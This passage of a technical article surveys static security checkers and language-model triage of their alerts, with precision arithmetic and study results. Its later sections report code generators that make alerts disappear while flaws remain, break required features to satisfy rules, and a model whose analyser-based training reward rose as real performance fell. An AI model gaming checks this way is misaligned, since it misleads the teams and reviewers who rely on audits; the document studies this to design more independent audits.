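Suppose a rule with a recall of 0.80 checks 10,000 endpoints and flags 2% of the safe ones. If 1% of the endpoints are flawed, it flags 80 of the 100 flawed ones and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones, so its precision is 80/278, or about 29%. If 10% are flawed, it flags 800 flawed endpoints and 180 safe ones, and its precision is about 82%.

In general, let p be the share of endpoints that are flawed, r the rule's recall and f its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of safe endpoints that it flags. Then

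precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

| Endpoints with a flaw | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 10% | 800 | 180 | 82% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 100 | 98% |

When flaws are rare, better recall hardly improves precision. If the rule found every flaw in the 1% case, its precision would rise only from 29% to 34%. Reaching 82% would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.2%.

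Benchmarks usually contain far more flaws than ordinary software. The OWASP Benchmark, a widely used collection of 2,740 small Java test cases, is 51.6% vulnerable. Xiong and Zhang ran four conventional tools on it, and at least one of them flagged more than 92% of the safe cases. After a language-model agent sorted the alerts, the best combination still flagged 6.3% of the safe cases. If it had kept every real flaw, its precision on the benchmark would be about 94%. The same error rates would give only 14% precision in a codebase where 1% of places are flawed.

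The problem also affects studies of AI-generated code, because many of them use tasks that invite security mistakes. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, CodeQL had a precision of 0.67 on a collection in which 39% of the programs were vulnerable. If only 5% had been vulnerable, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of about 0.14.

High precision may come entirely from the benchmark, as with the scanners that Lunghi and colleagues ran on SecEvalPlus, where most programs were insecure. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* reports a precision of 0.49 for Semgrep's security rules on C and C++ code, which is about what random flagging would achieve, because about half of the cases were vulnerable. The rules flagged 46% of the vulnerable cases and 47% of the repaired ones.

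Researchers should therefore report the false-alarm rate as well as precision. But a team can't simply put the published rate into the formula. Benchmarks often include safe code that closely resembles vulnerable code, so the false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary code. A company's own libraries and conventions may raise it, though.

### Letting a model decide

The simplest way to sort alerts is to give each one to a language model with the surrounding code and discard those it classifies as false. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, using 433 alerts that Tencent's own static analysis tool had raised on the company's advertising software. Developers and reviewers had already judged 105 to be real bugs and 328 to be false alarms. A person takes about ten minutes to read an alert, and at Tencent a second person checks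 every alert that the first considers false.

The researchers ran each method three times and used the majority verdict. The table compares a plain prompt with LLM4PFA, the most accurate method they tested. LLM4PFA uses static analysis to extract the conditions along the suspicious path, then uses a model to judge whether they can all be true at once.

| Method | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept |
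|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, GPT-4o | 45% | 66% |
| Plain prompt, Claude Opus 4 | 26% | 83% |
| LLM4PFA, GPT-4o | 98% | 75% |
| LLM4PFA, Qwen-3-Coder | 98% | 79% |
| LLM4PFA, DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 86% |
| LLM4PFA, Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 88% |

LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 would reduce the number of alerts people have to read from 433 to about 112. Sorting cost $0.12 and took 17 seconds per alert. With the model's explanations, reviewers needed about three minutes per alert instead of ten.

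However, the 321 discarded alerts would include about 13 real bugs. Du and colleagues note that the company expects a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, and no version of LLM4PFA did. They conclude that a model could replace one round of review, but some manual review is still necessary. The model tended to fail on long functions with many conditions. All the alerts concerned null pointers, array bounds or division by zero, so the results may not carry over to injection flaws.

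A language model can recognise more false alarms when it works as an agent that searches the project and proceeds in steps. Xiong and Zhang tested this on alerts from C and C++ code newer than the model's training data, and Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 95.5% of the false alarms as an agent but 36.4% with a plain prompt. The benefit depended on the model, and DeepSeek Chat got its best results on the OWASP Benchmark without an agent. Xiong and Zhang also warn that removing false alarms aggressively can suppress real vulnerabilities.

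A team that uses such a filter should at least make sure that technical failures don't hide alerts. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter that keeps the whole batch of alerts if the model doesn't respond or responds in the wrong format. This safeguard doesn't catch answers that are correctly formatted but wrong.

With this method, only the original alerts are deterministic. The model's verdict can change between runs, and a majority vote makes this less likely but does not prevent it. A person still has to read the alerts the model keeps and a sample of those it discards. The sample can't be very small, because with 13 real bugs among 321 discarded alerts, a reviewer would have to read 65 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

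### Letting a conventional analyser decide

An alert is false only if no possible execution triggers the error, and a model's explanation can't establish that. EVIDENT, the system in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, therefore has the model prepare the evidence and a conventional analyser decide whether the alert is false. It targets Linux kernel drivers, which are hard to analyse because they depend on so much of the surrounding system.

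For each alert, EVIDENT works as follows:

1. The model reads the alert and the surrounding code, then writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the necessary objects and calls the suspicious part of the driver.
2. The harness must let every relevant numeric input take any value its type allows. The model may choose how to connect objects, but not which numbers are plausible.
3. A fixed program checks that the harness has not narrowed these inputs, that the analysis reaches the suspicious operation, and that the harness does not bypass an earlier point on the reported path. If a check fails, the model can try again.
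4. Frama-C/Eva, an analyser that accounts for all possible values at once, examines the harness together with the driver's code. EVIDENT discards the alert only if Eva rules out the reported error. Otherwise the alert stays.

A flaw in an Android sound driver shows why the second step matters. The driver rejects numbers above 16 before using them to control a loop, but it accepts negative numbers, and some of these become large positive ones when the driver copies them into a smaller integer type. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both overlooked the flaw. A model writing a harness could make the same mistake by limiting the input to values from 0 to 16, and Eva would then correctly find no error in the harness. With the full range of inputs, Eva can't rule out the error, so the alert stays.

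The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings from Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier system in which a model decides, and with the coding agent Codex.

| Model | Method | False alarms discarded, of 160 | Confirmed bugs discarded, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 |
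| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 |

Filters that left the decision to the model discarded confirmed bugs with every model tested. EVIDENT discarded none, but it usually left more false alarms for people to read. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts a discarded bug and a remaining false alarm as equal errors. With GPT-5.5, BugLens classified 76.5% of the warnings correctly, compared with 71.0% for EVIDENT.

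The restrictions on the model seem essential. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values and the researchers switched off the checks, EVIDENT discarded nine confirmed bugs. Requiring full input ranges reduced this to one, and adding the checks reduced it to none. In another version, GPT-5.5 received Eva's results and made the final decision itself. It discarded four confirmed bugs, and it also discarded slightly fewer false alarms than Eva had.

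Although none of the 40 bugs were lost, the true loss rate could be as high as 7% (the 95% upper bound), even if the bugs were a random sample. The bugs were also not very varied, since 39 came from the same detector. The researchers had developed their checks on the same 200 warnings, although they used harnesses from a model that they left out of the final test. New warnings could therefore lead to harness mistakes that the checks don't cover.

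For a given harness, the checks and Eva's analysis are deterministic except for timeouts, which at worst leave a false alarm in place. The harness can differ between runs, but a team can store it and repeat the analysis. With GPT-5.5, a person would still have to read 98 of the 200 warnings, including 58 false alarms. Many of these remained because Eva was not precise enough or had an incomplete description of a function that the driver calls. Someone has to maintain those descriptions and, because the checks do not prove that a harness preserves every dangerous execution, examine some of the harnesses behind discarded warnings.

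EVIDENT costs about $0.50 and takes about ten minutes per alert. The study covers only memory and integer errors in C, so a team with Python web applications would need a different analyser and new checks.

### Requiring a demonstration

Antiproof allows its rules to raise many false alarms and counts a possible flaw as confirmed only if a test demonstrates it. A language model writes the rules and revises them until they find every known flaw in a collection of examples, and only then tries to reduce false alarms. The 32 finished rules cover 45 types of vulnerability.

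The rules run on an extended code property graph, which includes the virtual edges. For each sink, the checker computes R_S, the set of functions from which the program can reach the sink, and R_E, the set of functions that it can reach from a point where outside data enters. The sink becomes a candidate if the two sets have a function in common:

R_S ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

This test doesn't check whether the data reaches the sink. On its own, it would still flag the repaired invoice application, because the function that handles the request still calls `execute`. Other rules identify the relevant parts of a project and the places where an attacker can send data. Without the restriction to relevant parts, the benchmark scan would have produced 160,005 candidates instead of 32,705, with no additional known flaws.

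A model then tries to demonstrate each candidate in two ways. A proof of vulnerability shows that the flaw occurs in an instrumented copy of the program. A proof of exploitability must show that an attacker gains a specific ability on a realistic installation, such as reading a protected file. A small fixed program checks the result without considering the model's explanation. For file access, it places a random secret in a protected file and accepts the proof only if the attack returns that secret.

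Antiproof detected 64 of the 66 benchmark flaws with GPT-5.5 and 59 to 62 with four other models. Semgrep found 17, and CodeQL found 6. Claude Code and Codex found 37 to 39 when they searched directly for 30 minutes per target, though they might find more with more time or different prompts.

The result of 64 out of 66 may overstate how well the rules work on new projects. Shakevsky and colleagues collected more than 400 CVE reports from the projects they evaluated to study common patterns, and they used the benchmark's reports to label the flaws that the rules should find. They describe checks to catch rules that fit only one CVE or project, but they don't describe a test on held-out cases. The benchmark cases may therefore overlap with the examples used to revise the rules. Twenty of the flaws became public in 2025 or 2026, after the training data of some of the models ended, so those models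 are less likely to have remembered them. Those flaws could still overlap with the examples used to write the rules.

A scan of 50 widely used open-source systems provides better evidence, because it found flaws that nobody had reported:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the rules | 17,574 |
| Accepted proofs of vulnerability | 1,212 |
| Accepted proofs of exploitability | 510 |
| Findings selected for manual review and disclosure | 100 |
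| CVEs assigned so far | 12 |

The scan cost $2,828, or about $5.50 per proof of exploitability. The numbers do not measure the rules' precision, because a candidate without a proof may still be exploitable. The model may have missed the right attack or refused to try. Results also varied greatly between projects, with proofs for 49 of 251 candidates in vLLM, which runs language models, and 3 of 3,828 in the operating system FreeBSD. The 12 CVEs are not a success rate either, since disclosure was still in progress.

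A second run could confirm different candidates because the model's search for a proof is not deterministic, although the search for candidates and the program that judges a proof are. People have to review the judging programs and the test installations, which is much less work than reviewing every candidate because each is reused for many alerts. They also have to check the assumptions about what an attacker can do, which a model infers from each system's documentation. An attack that works only in a configuration nobody uses would be a false alarm with a valid proof. Antiproof does not yet cover flaws that take effect in a user's browser, such as cross-site scripting, which AI-generated code often contains.

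Someone must also decide what to do with the candidates that have no proof. Antiproof can use a model to rank them or discard some before testing, but discarding them brings back the risk of losing real flaws. A demonstration can only confirm a flaw, so EVIDENT's analysis, which can only dismiss alerts, could complement Antiproof's approach. A team could repair the flaws that a test demonstrates, discard the alerts that an analyser rules out, and have people read the rest in an order suggested by a model. A wrong judgement by that model would then delay the review of a real flaw but not remove it from the list.

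## What happens when the code generator sees the alerts

A team that finds flaws in AI-generated code will usually want the generator to repair them, and the easiest way is to give it the checker's alerts. This can help, but the checker is then no longer an independent audit, because the generator can revise the code until the alerts disappear. It might remove the flaw, break the feature that contained it, or change the code so that the rule no longer matches. The last two can happen without any intent to deceive, because a process that runs until no alerts remain accepts all three results.

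Suppose 100 of a team's programs are insecure and the checker flags 40 of them, with no false alarms. If the team knows that the checker's recall is about 0.40, it can estimate the total number of insecure programs from the alerts. The generator then revises the 40 flagged programs. It repairs 25 but changes the other 15 only in ways that remove the alert. The next scan raises no alerts, but 75 programs are still insecure, and the old recall figure no longer applies to them. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it.

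### Alerts while the model is writing

Lunghi and colleagues tested several ways of giving alerts to a model, using the three Python benchmarks on which they had compared alerts with independent measures of security. In one strategy, Steering, a control program runs Semgrep after each new line if the code so far is syntactically valid. If Semgrep raises an alert, the program deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue. If the same alert returns, the model starts again from the beginning. A similar strategy, Comment, writes the alert into the code as a comment.

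The researchers compared these with two older methods that revise finished programs for up to five rounds. FDSP gives the model a report from Bandit and has it try several repairs. Self-Refine has the model criticise its own code without any analyser. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the benchmark most favourable to static analysis:

| Strategy | Programs that work | Work and are secure | Work and raise no alerts | Output tokens, relative to no feedback |
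|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1.0 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7 |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3 |

Steering increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure by about 12 percentage points, but reduced the share that worked by 14 points. Self-Refine did almost as well without an analyser but needed more than ten times as many tokens. The alerts therefore seem to have reduced the tokens needed for repair rather than improved the repairs. Steering saved less time than tokens because running Semgrep after every line is slow. Steering took 9.6 times as long as writing the program without feedback, compared with 8.0 times for FDSP.

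No strategy significantly increased the share of working, secure programs for either Qwen2.5 model on any benchmark. On SecEvalPlus, where the analysers flag few of the insecure programs, DeepSeek did not improve significantly either.

Steering looked much more effective when judged by alerts than by the security measure. With DeepSeek on RiskyPy, it increased the share of working programs without alerts by 47 percentage points, about four times the increase in the share of working, secure programs. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the share of working programs without alerts rose by 22 points, while the share of working, secure programs fell slightly. The same gap appeared in the 12 comparisons mentioned earlier, in which RiskyPy's language-model judge confirmed only two security gains, both with DeepSeek.

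Hidden flaws explain only part of the gap. Many of the working programs the analysers originally flagged were already secure, so removing those alerts could not improve them. The judge also makes mistakes.

### Alerts that disappear while the flaw remains

Lunghi and colleagues compared each program written with Steering to the version written without feedback to see what happened to individual alerts. Each case in the table is one rule that interrupted the writing of one program. They call a case "Solved" if the rule no longer raises an alert and an insecure program has become secure and still works, and "Silenced" if the alert is gone and the program works but is still insecure.

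| Model | Cases | Solved | Silenced | Program broken by the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 106 | 1 | 9 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 320 | 15 | 20 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 354 | 64 | 28 | 32 |

In most of the remaining cases, the alert remained or the program had been secure without feedback. Silenced cases make up 6% to 9% of the total, and 9% to 12% on RiskyPy. A team that relies on alerts would count both Solved and Silenced cases as successes. Of these apparent successes, 30% of DeepSeek's and 57% of Qwen2.5-72B's were Silenced.

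These figures are upper bounds on how often a model hid a flaw. The researchers judged the security of the whole program, so a case also counts as Silenced if the model fixed the flagged line but another flaw remained elsewhere.

Whether feedback helped depended largely on the kind of repair. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one is a small substitution, and DeepSeek solved 30 of 99 such cases and broke two programs. Removing `eval`, a function that runs text as code, often means rewriting the code around it. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke no programs, while Qwen2.5-72B solved two of 63 and broke 23.

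### Alerts that contradict the task

BaxBench's most frequent alert comes from a Semgrep rule that flags a network setting the tasks require. The Steering prompt instructed the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task. The models still removed the setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule raised an alert and the version written without feedback worked. Without the setting, an application typically accepts connections only from its own machine, so its developer may not notice the problem until it is deployed.

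With DeepSeek, Steering reduced the share of working BaxBench applications from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that were both working and secure from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share that the test attacks could exploit also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%. This last drop is not by itself evidence of better security, because an attack also fails when nobody can reach the application.

Developers often ignore false alarms, which leaves working code unchanged, but a model that acts on every alert can break that code. The models did not always act on alerts. When a rule flagged requests to web addresses chosen while the program runs, which many RiskyPy tasks require, DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that contradict the task before the model sees them, because telling the model to ignore them is not enough. They also suggest letting a model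 contest an alert by citing the specification. A person or program would then have to check the model's argument, as FLINT's verifier does for authorization.

### Feedback from attacks on the running program

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* proposes giving the generator evidence of what its code did when run, rather than an alert about how the code looks. In its system, FALCON, a language model writes scripts that call the new code with hostile input but do not predict the result. A fixed program rejects scripts that replace the code under test or carry out the dangerous operation themselves, then runs the rest in an isolated environment and records what happens. Fixed checks look for crashes and signs of known weaknesses, and a language model judges only the recordings that these checks leave undecided. If FALCON finds a violation, it sends the generator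 the input and the recording.

A script might send the invoice application the text `x' OR '1'='1`, and the recording would show the application returning every invoice. If a revision only stopped a rule from matching, the same request would still return every invoice.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 mini revise its solutions to the 119 tasks in the CWEval benchmark for up to five rounds, with four kinds of feedback. They compared the improvement measured by each kind of feedback with the improvement on functional and security tests hidden from the generator.

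| Feedback | Reported improvement, in points | Improvement on hidden tests, in points |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL alerts | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| A language model reading the code | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Model-written tests with expected results | 11.8 | −1.7 |

CodeQL is the only graph checker in these repair experiments, and its small reported gain was real. Its main limitation was missing about two-thirds of the insecure cases in a separate part of the study, which left the generator with little to act on. Feedback from the language model that read the code led to a much larger reported gain, but the hidden tests showed no gain. Alerts from a deterministic checker may therefore be safer feedback than a model's opinion, at least over a few rounds of repair.

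Training a model on the alerts optimises for them much more strongly. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a static analyser's score as part of its reward. The reward kept rising during training, but performance on hidden tests eventually fell. The final model passed 38.8% of the hidden functional and security tests, compared with 49.3% when FALCON supplied the security score and 57.3% when the analyser's and FALCON's scores were averaged. Averaging the analyser's score with that of a learned security model gave only 38.0%, so a second indirect measure did not make up for the lack of evidence from running the program.

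FALCON can find only flaws that its attacks trigger, and only in code it can run. It also helped less in larger projects. On 186 tasks in existing Python projects, it raised the share of GPT-5.4's changes that met the benchmark's security criteria from 20.3% to 25.3%.

### Shared blind spots

An audit may not be independent when the same model writes both the code and the rules, even if the generator never sees the alerts. A model that misses a danger when writing code might also miss it when writing rules. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes this risk when models from one family write and review code, but does not measure it. Nobody appears to have measured it for security rules either, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

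AI systems tend to make the same programming mistakes. If two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests and their failures are independent, they should share about one failure (10 × 10 / 100). *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems and found far more shared failures than this calculation predicts. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain when all the programs came from one model, so using different models helps.

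In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), coding agents wrote 48 programs from one specification. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake, made by agents from different companies and in different programming languages, was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very poor program caused more than half of the individual failures, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An unclear security policy could likewise mislead both a code generator and a rule writer.

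The security flaws in different models' code also overlap. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical prompts for automation tools and found only three vulnerabilities that were unique to one model. But *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* found that each model has its own mix of weaknesses, which recurs across kinds of application. Both findings can be true if models make the same types of mistake at different rates.

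Measurements outside programming also suggest that models from different companies are not independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. Taking a majority vote does not reliably solve it. On a legal benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

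A model may still catch its own flaws when it writes a rule, because recognising a mistake is a different task from avoiding it. In Blain and Noiseux's experiment, models recognised 70 of their own 89 flawed programs as vulnerable. FALCON used the same model to write the code and the attacks, and still produced a large gain on hidden tests.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by the model that wrote the material with reviews by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, in fresh sessions, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model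 from another company did no better than the original model. Because the errors were planted, the experiment does not show how well a model finds the mistakes it tends to make itself.

A model's context may matter as much as the choice of model. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write tests for faulty programs. Tests written in the same conversation where the model had produced the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone. Models that saw the code often wrote tests that triggered the fault but did not report it, probably because the expected results in the tests were wrong. A rule writer that sees a faulty safeguard in the generated code could similarly accept it as a sanitizer, although nobody has tested this.

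### Keeping part of the audit out of sight

A team can send the generator the alerts from some rules and reserve other rules for the audit. The generator should not have access to the reserved rules or their results, so the team may need to store them outside the repository that a coding agent can read. If the team later uses a reserved rule's alerts for repair, it needs a new rule for the audit.

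The rules reserved for the audit also have to cover different patterns from those used for feedback. Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the most common patterns in Lunghi and colleagues' benchmarks, and their alert rates rose and fell together on RiskyPy. Using one for feedback and the other for the audit would therefore provide little independence.

Even a good set of reserved rules misses flaws, so the team should judge security by something other than the checker. It can use security tests or attacks that the generator has not seen, and have a specialist examine a sample of programs whose alerts have disappeared. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) concludes that the changed code alone isn't enough to judge a repair, and that tests must show that the flaw is gone and the program still works. Tests of whether the program works should run in conditions like the deployed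 application's, or they may miss a server that accepts connections only from its own machine.

The experiments also suggest selecting which alerts to send back to the code generator. Alerts help a capable model most when the repair is small, and the team should remove any that flag behavior the application requires. For writing the rules, it seems sensible to start a new conversation and give the model the security policy or a description of the flaw before it sees any generated code. A strong model from another company may find more gaps, but someone who knows the application still has to check the policy.

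The team should also record the alerts on each program's first draft, before any feedback, because they are a better guide to how the generator's security is changing than the alerts on the final version. They can still mislead if the generator's developer used the same public rules in training, which a team usually can't find out.
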